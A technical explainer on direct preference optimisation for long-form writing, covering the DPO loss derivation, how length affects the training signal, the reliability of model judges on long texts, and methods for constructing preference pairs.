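# Direct preference optimisation for long-form writing: signal, reference constraint and length

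## What DPO optimises and how long the texts are

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a judge preferred. Training raises the model's probability of the preferred response relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure used to train earlier chat models such as ChatGPT. The experiments covered continuations of film reviews, summaries of Reddit posts and single replies in a dialogue, all of them short, whereas users now ask language models for reports and stories of ten thousand words or more. The DPO loss has no length term, but the scores it compares are sums over every word of a response, so a hundredfold change in length could matter a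 good deal.

A language model works on tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To write, it draws one token, appends it and repeats. The probability of a complete response $y$ of $T$ tokens is therefore a product:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

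where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

The model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, and is written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Before applying DPO, developers normally train the model on example responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A frozen copy of the SFT model serves as the *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the policy starts out identical to it. A *preference pair* consists of a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ to the same prompt ($w$ for winning, $l$ for losing). In the original recipe, the SFT model writes both responses and people pick the better one. For a public dialogue dataset whose source model was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the chosen responses and used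 it as the reference, so that the texts in the pairs would be closer to what the reference model would write.

### From a reward to a loss

RLHF has two steps. Developers fit a reward model $r(x,y)$, which scores a response, to human comparisons, and then use reinforcement learning to find a policy that scores well without straying far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

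The second term is a penalty, equal to the coefficient beta times the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence of the policy from the reference model. This divergence is the average of the *log-ratio* $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over texts sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise, and for text it adds up over tokens. A larger beta penalises departures from the reference model more heavily. Without the penalty, the policy can drift into texts that the reward model scores inaccurately, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

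This problem has an exact solution. For a given prompt, put both terms under one average and divide by $-\beta$, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]$$

Now define a new distribution over responses,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

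in which $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. With this definition the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*]-\log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is thus the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. If one response has a reward higher than another's by beta, its odds against that other response grow by a factor of $e$, about 2.7.

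The formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text that could possibly follow the prompt. DPO runs it backwards. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log Z(x)+\beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

What remains is to connect rewards with the judge's choices. The standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, a model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between two scores:

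$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, a difference of 1 means 73% and a difference of 3 means 95%. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for each and disappears in the subtraction. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, ask for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, and the result is the DPO loss, in which $\ell_\theta(y)$ is short for a response's log-ratio, $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$:

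$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_w)-\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

DPO uses an ordinary two-way classification loss on a fixed set of pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Writing the reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ loses no generality, provided the reference model gives every response a positive probability. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same best policy, and Rafailov and colleagues proved that each family of such functions has exactly one member of this form.

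The derivation relies on assumptions that real data can violate. Bradley-Terry assumes that a single score lies behind each choice and that preferences are transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C will tend to prefer A to C. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference methods, note that human judgments violate both conditions, and that cycles arise when different qualities decide different comparisons. A long text gives a judge more qualities to weigh, so the problem probably grows with length, though this is an inference rather than a measured result. Raheja and Pochhi also point out that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum. The loss compares log-ratios on the texts in the dataset and never measures, during training, how far the policy has moved from the reference model on the texts it would write itself.

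### A sum over tokens

The score that DPO gives a response is its *implicit reward*. Since the log-probability of a text is a sum, so is this:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\ell_\theta(y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The *margin* $m$ is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$. The original derivation treats a whole response as a single action. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) rederived DPO with each token as a separate action and got the same loss. The margin is then a sum of $N$ terms minus a sum of $M$ terms, where $N$ and $M$ are the two responses' lengths and can differ. The loss does not divide either sum by its length. It also gives every token the same weight, as Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) emphasise in *Se-DPO*, although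 a single wrong token can decide a judge's choice and filler words rarely affect it.

How the loss moves the policy is visible in its gradient, the direction of steepest increase, which training follows downhill:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Inside the bracket, one term pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and the other pushes that of the rejected response down. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ scales both. It is close to 1 when the implicit rewards strongly favour the rejected response, exactly one half when the margin is zero, and close to 0 when the margin is large and positive, so such pairs have almost no further effect. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero and every pair has weight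 one half and loss $\log 2\approx0.693$, whatever its length. These values differ between short and long texts only once the policy starts to change. The weight is essential. When Rafailov and colleagues tried raising the probability of chosen texts and lowering that of rejected ones without it, the model's summaries degenerated into a single repeated word.

In this small example of the arithmetic, the prompt is "Describe the sea", the chosen response is "Grey and restless" and the rejected response is "It is very big". The example counts each word as one token and ignores the end-of-text marker. The probabilities below are invented and represent a policy that has already had some training.

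| Response | Token | Reference model | Policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Grey | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.693 |
| Chosen | and | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Chosen | restless | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.405 |
| Rejected | It | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.693 |
| Rejected | is | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Rejected | very | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.223 |
| Rejected | big | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The log-ratios add up to 1.099 for the chosen response and −0.916 for the rejected one. With beta at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.110 and −0.092, and the margin $m$ is 0.201. The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.598, and the weight $\sigma(-m)$ from 0.5 to 0.45. In the next update, the factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)=0.045$ multiplies the gradient of all seven log-probabilities, including those of tokens whose probability has not changed. The sign is positive for the three chosen tokens and negative for the four rejected ones.

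Multiplying down the columns shows that the policy gives the chosen response a probability of 0.0060 and the rejected response 0.0064, so it would still write the rejected one slightly more often, even though the margin is positive. This can happen because DPO scores a response by how much its probability has changed from the reference model's, so a response that started out more likely can score lower and still be more likely.

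### Eighty tokens and thirteen thousand

As a common rule of thumb, three words of English prose are about four tokens, though the ratio varies with the language and the model's tokenizer. A 10,000-word text is therefore roughly 13,000 tokens long.

Researchers first studied DPO on much shorter texts. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) tabulated response lengths for two standard human-preference datasets in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogue dataset, the chosen responses average 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, with medians of 57 and 51. In the Reddit summarisation data, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. A 10,000-word text is about 170 times as long as the average chosen dialogue response and about 350 times as long as the average chosen summary. DPO models trained on these datasets showed length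 exploitation, writing answers about twice as long as those in the data, but even a 160-token answer is only about a paragraph.

The early evidence for DPO comes from texts in this length range. On the Reddit summaries, Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge model outputs against human-written summaries, and measured a win rate of about 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. In a direct comparison, human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The customary beta settings come from the same experiments, which used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for the summaries, without seriously trying to tune them. In one sample from the appendix, a user requests help with an essay on the civil rights movement. The response contains a paragraph of background and a question about what kind of essay the user wants, then breaks off at the generation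 limit after about 200 words.

Models can now handle far longer texts. The 2024 LongWriter project aimed for outputs of more than 10,000 words, and *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports a context window of 262,144 tokens for a Swiss family of open models. But a context window limits the prompt and response together, and a model with a very long one can still have learned its preferences from pairs of short answers.

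### DPO among the training methods of 2026

At the start of 2024, DPO was close to a default for open models. Park and colleagues found that nine of the top ten models on a widely watched public leaderboard had been trained with it. It is still common, but now usually as one of several stages, often after SFT and before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers, for example to mathematics problems. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives this order for two open model families, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning consistently gave better final results when it started from the DPO model rather than the SFT model, which is a reason to keep the DPO stage. More SFT on the chosen responses alone lowered scores on every test, so the gain from DPO must have come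 from the contrast with the rejected responses.

Other developers use DPO as a finishing step after reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues do this, and DPO is the last stage for the larger of their two models. The final stage in *Ministral 3* (2026) is *online* DPO, in which the current policy writes new responses during training and a reward model scores them. This stage is meant to improve conversation and instruction-following. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes the same variant, which was meant to fix faults including generation that never stops. Some developers still use offline DPO, which trains on a fixed dataset. *Jais 2* (2026), which covers a family of Arabic-centred models, reports a dataset of more than 200,000 pairs. The small model in *Limite 1B* (2026) went through one pass of DPO, with each implicit reward averaged over the response's tokens.

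Some training recipes leave out DPO. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that developers often skip preference tuning when they train for reasoning or for agents, where a program can check the outcome. Long-form writing has no such check, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes no DPO stage even for tasks that are hard to verify. Its developers trained specialist models with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, using a language model to judge outputs against written rubrics where a program could not. They then distilled the specialists into a single model.

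## How preference pairs for long texts are made, and how reliable they are

DPO requires a judgement of which text in each pair is better, and for long texts this is slow to obtain. At 240 words a minute, reading two 10,000-word drafts takes about 83 minutes, so reading 10,000 such pairs would take nearly 14,000 hours. Judging long texts is also hard because, as Pham, Sun and Iyyer (2024) note in *Suri*, an annotator has to check whether separate parts of the text follow the instructions while also weighing coherence and informativeness. They therefore considered DPO infeasible for their own texts, which ran from about 2,000 to 5,000 words. The usual alternatives are to have a model judge the pairs or to construct each pair so that the better text is known in advance.

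### Drafts scored by a model

The method closest to the original recipe samples several drafts for each prompt, scores them with a model, and takes the best as the chosen response and a lower-scoring one as the rejected response. The LongWriter project did this with four drafts per prompt. Some researchers use a tree search to collect pairs of passages while a text is still incomplete. The scoring model can be a reward model or a general chat model with a scoring prompt, and in both cases its mistakes carry over into the pairs.

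Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, tested more than 20 such judges. Their benchmark covers question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. More than 15 models wrote the responses. For each prompt outside mathematics, GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria and scored the responses against them, and the researchers selected one response as chosen and three lower-scoring ones as rejected. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the chosen response with each rejected one, and the researchers kept the set only if the chosen response clearly won all three comparisons. In mathematics, the correctness of the solution determined which responses were chosen and which were rejected. The chosen responses average 3,208 tokens and the rejected ones 2,741, about a quarter of the length of a 10,000-word text.

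Outside mathematics, a judge gets credit only when it ranks the chosen response above all three others, so guessing would score 25%. A reward model with 3 billion parameters had the best overall score, 74.9%, followed closely by GPT-4.1 at 74.6%. The table compares four judges' scores on this benchmark with their scores on RewardBench 1 and 2, two older benchmarks of mostly short responses.

| Judge | Long-form, overall | Long-form, writing only | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench 1 |
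|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 72.7 | 79.7 | 76.5 | 95.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 69.9 | 72.2 | 75.3 | 94.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.0 | 72.2 | 64.7 | 84.2 |
| GPT-4o | 60.9 | 56.9 | 64.9 | 86.7 |

Length itself seems to have little effect on how well judges perform, at least up to a few thousand tokens. RewardBench 2 mostly uses the same one-against-three format as the long-form test, and the average difference between the two over the 22 listed judges is only 1.5 points. Huang and colleagues conclude that judges are much worse at long texts than at ordinary ones, and every judge with both scores does score 14 to 28 points lower on the long-form test than on RewardBench 1. But RewardBench 1 asks for a choice between two responses, where guessing scores 50%, so most of that drop probably comes from the harder format.

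The way a developer asks for the judgment makes a bigger difference. GPT-4.1 fell from 74.6% to 53.1% when it had to score each response separately instead of picking the best of four, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 73.6% to 40.8%. Chat models often gave several responses the same score, and the benchmark counts a tie as an error. When a developer is making preference pairs, a tie would more often mean losing a usable pair than getting a wrong label.

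A second experiment isolated the effect of length. Huang and colleagues generated responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and made two copies of each, inserting a false statement or harmful content into one and a correct or harmless counterpart at the same place in the other. They tested one insertion point for every thousand tokens, for a total of 7,200 pairs. GPT-4o found the error reliably in texts of one or two thousand tokens, but its accuracy declined as the texts grew, and it missed errors in the middle more often than those near either end. A Skywork reward model, which outputs a single number rather than a written verdict, stayed much more accurate as length increased. It was most accurate when the error came late in the text. Huang and colleagues suggest that such models learn to give more weight to the later part of their input, because the two texts in a training pair share the prompt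 at the start and differ only after it. Such a model could miss a weak opening chapter, though the experiment tested only planted errors, not faults of structure or style.

### Agreement with human readers

Models produced most of the labels in Long-form RewardBench, so the benchmark largely measures agreement with other models. Chen, Dong and colleagues criticise this as circular in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026). The labels are also hard to reproduce. GPT-4o, which gave the original scores, picked the labelled winner only 60.9% of the time.

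Chen and colleagues built LongJudgeBench, an expert-labelled benchmark whose texts average 9,250 tokens and include research reports, scientific surveys, medical reviews and creative writing. They tested seven models as judges, with and without scoring rubrics and reference answers. Mean accuracy across all combinations was 0.56, where guessing between two texts would give 0.5, and the best combination reached 0.67. On creative writing, the mean was 0.58 and the best result 0.64. Adding a rubric raised accuracy on one set of research reports from 0.55 to 0.71, but left it unchanged on creative writing. The judges included GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, and stronger models have appeared since, so current judges may do better.

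Here too, the effect of length was mixed. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy declined with length within three of the six datasets. Creative writing was not one of the three, but its texts are fairly short, with a median of about 2,200 tokens.

Some of the errors can easily be caught by judging each pair twice, with the order of the texts swapped. When Chen and colleagues did this on the creative pairs, the rate at which the judge's preference changed ranged from 10.6% for Kimi K2.6 to 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 62%. A developer can discard the pairs with contradictory judgements, but judging every pair twice doubles the cost.

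Finer-grained judgments of fiction are no better. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's ratings of human-written stories with people's ratings on 11 dimensions. The rank correlation exceeded 0.30 only for elaboration. For surprise it was 0.01, so the model's ratings had almost no relation to how surprising people found the stories.

People may not agree on long texts either, and figures on this are scarce. In He, Yang and colleagues (2026), *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, three annotators rated 100 long outputs for fluency, coherence and adherence to instructions. Their intraclass correlation was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, but the outputs came from models of very unequal ability, some of which tended to break off early or fall into loops. Choosing between two competent drafts is harder, so agreement is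 probably lower.

Random errors in the labels weaken DPO's signal without changing its direction. If a judge agrees with experts on 58% of pairs of a certain kind and errs at random, the margin that minimises the DPO loss on those pairs is $\log(0.58/0.42)\approx0.32$, compared with 2.2 for a judge that agrees 90% of the time. More pairs can compensate for the weaker signal. Systematic errors are worse because more pairs only reinforce them. The best-documented one is a preference for length.

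### Length bias and drafts of unequal length

A judge may pick the longer of two texts because it is more complete, rather than because it is longer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the two explanations with one test in which the longer response contains added filler and another in which the shorter response has been cut off. Three of the five judges favoured the padded response, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference, while Claude slightly disfavoured it at −0.12. These four judges all recognised the complete response in at least 88% of the truncation tests.

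Earlier studies also found signs of length bias. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites work in which GPT-4 systematically preferred long answers even when they were wrong. *Penalizing Length* (2025) summarises findings that a reward based on length alone can reproduce much of the improvement from RLHF, and that models that evaluate translations mark fewer errors when the input is longer. Chen and colleagues describe a 12,000-token answer to a user who had asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation was uncertain. The answer covered software syntax and general background at length but gave the actual problem only a few sentences. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

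The damage from this bias depends on how much the drafts differ in length, and drafts of very long texts differ enormously. He et al. built a benchmark, VOLTBench, that measures this variation by running each prompt five times. The tasks include stories, diaries, dialogues, building designs and code in 5 to 500 sections, with a total length of up to 100,000 words. The models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, fell far short of the longer targets. About half the attempts at up to 50 sections failed, and beyond 50 sections no model completed the task as instructed. Some stopped early with a friendly closing remark, while others jumped from the tenth chapter to the last or repeated the same words until the end.

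In a story task with 100 sections and a target of 20,000 words, GPT-4o mini averaged 959 words and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 1,854. LongWriter-8B, a model fine-tuned for long outputs, averaged 6,320 words with a standard deviation of 2,866. Its standard deviation in VOLTBench was as high as 103% of its mean length. Variation can remain large even when a model reaches its target. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 24,068 words with a standard deviation of 7,300 when asked for a continuous 20,000-word novel without prescribed chapters.

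These figures give a rough idea of the length difference within a pair. If lengths follow a normal distribution, two random drafts differ in length by 1.13 standard deviations on average. That is about 3,200 words (4,300 tokens) for LongWriter-8B on the story task and about 8,200 words for Qwen2.5-7B on the novel.

Length is therefore confounded with quality in these pairs, and a better judge can't fully remove the problem. He and colleagues found that the most variable outputs mainly reflected early stopping and repetitive loops, rather than different ways of telling the story. A draft that breaks off after two chapters should lose, as should one that runs on in a loop, so correct labels will often coincide with a large difference in length. Usually the longer text wins, though sometimes the shorter one does, and a judge biased towards length adds to the longer text's wins. The writing portion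 of Long-form RewardBench has the same imbalance, with chosen texts averaging 2,779 tokens and rejected ones 2,090. Huang and colleagues defend it on the grounds that detail is valuable in long answers, which is reasonable for an evaluation. But a DPO label records only which text won, so the training signal cannot separate better plotting from an extra 4,000 tokens. Developers can reduce the problem by discarding drafts that miss the requested length and pairing only those of similar length, though few drafts may remain if the model is unreliable.

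### Pairing a stronger model's text with a weaker one's

Another approach uses no judge. One model writes every chosen response and a weaker model writes every rejected one, so the label depends only on which model wrote the response. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this can work even when neither model writes very well, because the model being trained can learn from the difference in quality between the two responses, the delta, and improve beyond the level of the chosen one. This can happen even when the chosen response is no better than what the trained model already writes, so that SFT on it would bring no benefit or do harm.

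The first test of the idea measured the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used 5.9 on average. After SFT on answers with three headings, it used 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it used 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs brought the number down to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. The experiment supports the hypothesis. It also shows that DPO can push a small, consistent difference far beyond anything in the data, which is a risk when pairs are confounded.

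In a realistic test, Geng and colleagues replaced the preference data of Tülu 3 with pairs whose chosen responses came from Qwen2.5-3B and whose rejected ones came from Qwen2.5-1.5B. For the original data, GPT-4o had scored responses from many strong models at a cost of about $10,000. Training on the new pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. GPT-4o's judgements matched 80.5% of the new labels, and relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o brought no overall gain. In a comparison of 21 model pairings, results improved as the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings lowered performance, both with chosen responses from a 72-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from 14- or 32-billion-parameter models in the same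 family. Those rejected responses were much better than anything the trained model could write, and training against them may also have suppressed good qualities in the model's writing.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, put the emphasis elsewhere. They show that if chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

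$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Changing $\pi_l$ only where $\pi_w$ is small has little effect on the texts that this policy favours, so they argue that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. In their experiments, better chosen responses consistently improved the result, even with the quality gap held constant, while the quality of the rejected responses made little difference. Geng and colleagues found instead that improving the chosen responses mattered little once they were about as good as the model's own. Under both accounts, chosen responses should not be far below the model's own level. For long writing, the safe course under either account is to take the chosen text from the best available writer and the rejected one from a clearly weaker model.

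The evidence for delta learning comes from answers of several hundred tokens, and none of the 11 benchmarks tests long writing. The developers of Olmo 3 later adopted the approach for a much larger model. The length gap between chosen and rejected responses also differs from that in judged pairs. In the best of Geng and colleagues' datasets, the rejected responses were slightly longer than the chosen ones, at 777 tokens against 709. In another they averaged 1,318 against 777, possibly because very small models sometimes repeat themselves up to the generation limit. When GPT-4o relabelled the best dataset, the trained model's answers grew by about 200 characters. For very long texts, the rejected responses could easily be the shorter ones. On the 20,000-word story task in VOLTBench, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged only 142 words, so pairing it with a capable long-form writer would mostly teach the policy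 to write more.

### One text with two instructions

Pham and colleagues paired each text with two instructions, so they didn't have to compare texts. They collected 20,000 human-written texts from fan fiction, books and web pages, cut to between 2,048 and 5,024 words. GPT-4 Turbo read each text and wrote an instruction that could have produced it, with a main goal and about ten constraints. It then wrote a corrupted version that kept the goal but changed each constraint just enough that the text no longer satisfied it. For example, "narrate in the first person" might become "narrate in the third person". In a check of 30 texts, human annotators found that the texts fully satisfied about 87% of the original constraints.

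The training method, I-ORPO, adapts odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), a relative of DPO that combines SFT with a preference term and uses no reference model. For a text $y$, its true instruction $x_w$ and the corrupted instruction $x_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{I-ORPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y\mid x_w)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y\mid x_l)}\right),\qquad \text{odds}_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-P_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

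with $\lambda=0.4$. The first term trains the model to write the human text. The second makes that text more probable under the true instruction than under the corrupted one. Because the same text appears on both sides, the pair contains no length difference to exploit, and nobody has to judge which of two drafts is better. In exchange, the contrast teaches the model only to heed its instructions. Any improvement in prose or structure has to come from the SFT term.

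DPO cannot take over this construction unchanged, because with two different prompts the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ no longer cancels.

I-ORPO raised the average output length of Mistral-7B-Instruct from about 1,100 tokens to 5,100, but SFT alone reached 4,800, so the preference term contributed little of the extra length. Human annotators generally preferred the I-ORPO model's texts to the SFT model's because the I-ORPO texts worked in the constraints more coherently and informatively. Pham and colleagues used human annotators after finding that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not reliably evaluate the long responses.

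The I-ORPO model did worse at greater lengths. He and colleagues report its results on LongBench-Write, a test of long writing with separate scores out of 100 for length and quality. On requests for 4,000 to 20,000 words, it scored 22.6 for length and 44.0 for quality, against 77.9 and 79.9 for LongWriter-8B. The two models have different base models and training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the loss itself. None of the I-ORPO model's training texts were longer than 5,024 words, so it had no examples of most of the lengths in this range.

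## How one preference label is spread over thousands of tokens

Suppose a judge compares two 20,000-token reports and correctly picks the better one. The deciding flaw may be a single contradiction, or one report may be better written on every page. DPO receives the same label in both cases. Written out token by token, the direction in which one pair moves the policy is

$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})-\sum_{t=1}^{M}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})\right]$$

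The factor outside the bracket is the same for all $N+M$ tokens. The sentence with the contradiction therefore gets the same weight as the table of contents, and a clumsy paragraph in the chosen report gets the same upward push as the best paragraph.

Tokens with equal weight in the loss can still change by different amounts. A language model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If a token has probability $p$, raising its score increases its log-probability at the rate $1-p$. The push on a token's own score is therefore 80 times as strong at a probability of 0.2 as at 0.99, and near-certain tokens, such as the second half of a familiar name, contribute little. Because the push depends on how predictable a token is rather than how important it is, an unexpected adjective gets a strong push whether or not the judge cared about it.

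The usual word for this problem, dilution, covers three separate effects: early saturation, noise, and the dominance of long pairs in a batch. Of the first two, a lower beta helps only with saturation and more pairs help only with noise. The calculations below follow from the formulas under stated assumptions and are not measurements from training runs.

### Early saturation

At a margin of 2, the loss on a pair has fallen from 0.693 to 0.127 and its weight $\sigma(-m)$ from 0.5 to 0.12. With beta at 0.1, this margin requires the log-ratio of the chosen text to exceed that of the rejected one by 20 nats. (A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, so adding one nat to a log-probability multiplies the probability by $e$.) The required total is the same at every length. If both texts have $T$ tokens, each supplies half the gap, and each spreads its half evenly, the change per token is

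$$\frac{m}{2\beta T}=\frac{10}{T}\ \text{nats}$$

At 300 tokens, the change per token is 0.033 nats, enough to raise a token's probability from 0.200 to 0.207. At 20,000 tokens it is 0.0005 nats, which raises the same probability from 0.2000 to 0.2001. By then the pair has lost most of its influence on training, although the policy's predictions have hardly changed. The policy will almost certainly never reproduce either text word for word, so training is useful for how it changes the policy's behaviour in similar contexts, and there the next-word probabilities will be nearly the same as before.

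Unreliable labels lower the target margin further. For a judge that is 58% accurate, the target is 0.32, and under the same assumptions a 20,000-token pair reaches it with a change of only 0.00008 nats per token.

The most doubtful assumption is that the shift is spread evenly across tokens. If ten tokens in each text accounted for the whole shift, each would have to change by one nat, however long the texts were. Early saturation is therefore a problem only to the extent that training spreads the shift over many tokens. The required average change also depends on beta. A beta of 0.0015 would bring it back to 0.033 nats at 20,000 tokens, and length-normalised DPO, which *Limite 1B* uses with a beta of 5, makes the required change independent of length.

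However, a lower loss does not always mean a better model. In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens and found that the best DPO settings barely reduced the loss. That model won 41.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and 30.4% on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model compares answers with those of a fixed competitor. When they trained until the loss converged, the win rates fell to 30.7% and 17.9%. The model had scored 30.6% and 21.4% before DPO, so training to convergence left it about the same on AlpacaEval 2 and worse on Arena-Hard.

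The policy can change meaningfully while the loss barely moves. The best run used a beta of 0.01; at a beta of 0.1, the win rates were lower, at 34.8% and 26.7%. With a beta of 0.01, a margin of 0.1 lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.644 but requires a gap of 10 nats. The loss is therefore a poor measure of progress even on short answers. On very long texts, the loss could instead fall almost to zero while the policy's predictions stay nearly the same.

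### Noise from the rest of the text

Two independently written drafts differ in many ways unrelated to the judge's choice, such as names, settings, turns of phrase and the order of examples. An update favours all of these features in the chosen text and disfavours those in the rejected one. Over many pairs, these effects tend to cancel because an irrelevant feature appears about as often in chosen texts as in rejected ones. The number of pairs needed depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which changes with text length.

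In a simple model of this, $k$ tokens in a pair carry the difference in quality, and each contributes an amount $\mu$ in the direction that training should take. Every token in both texts also contributes random variation with standard deviation $s$, independently of the others. The signal is then $k\mu$, the noise is $s\sqrt{2T}$, and their ratio is

$$\frac{k\mu}{s\sqrt{2T}}$$

If a fixed number of tokens carries the difference, the ratio falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. If one text is better throughout, $k$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the ratio rises in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. The table gives the ratio for the invented values $\mu=1$ and $s=0.2$.

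| Tokens per text | Ten decisive tokens at every length | Decisive tokens equal to 1/30 of the length |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.8 | 5.3 |
| 20,000 | 0.25 | 16.7 |

Averaging over $n$ independent pairs improves the ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. If the number of decisive tokens is fixed, 20,000-token texts therefore need about 67 times as many pairs as 300-token texts for the same precision. If the difference runs throughout the text, they need about 1/67 as many. Longer texts make it harder to learn from an isolated plot hole but easier to learn from consistently better prose.

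The assumption of independence makes long texts look more informative than they are. A story set in a lighthouse has lighthouse vocabulary on every page, and a first-person narrator affects nearly every sentence. The variation from such choices grows in proportion to length rather than to its square root, so it does not average out within a text. In the extreme case, a pair of novels provides only one comparison between two sets of global choices, however many tokens they contain.

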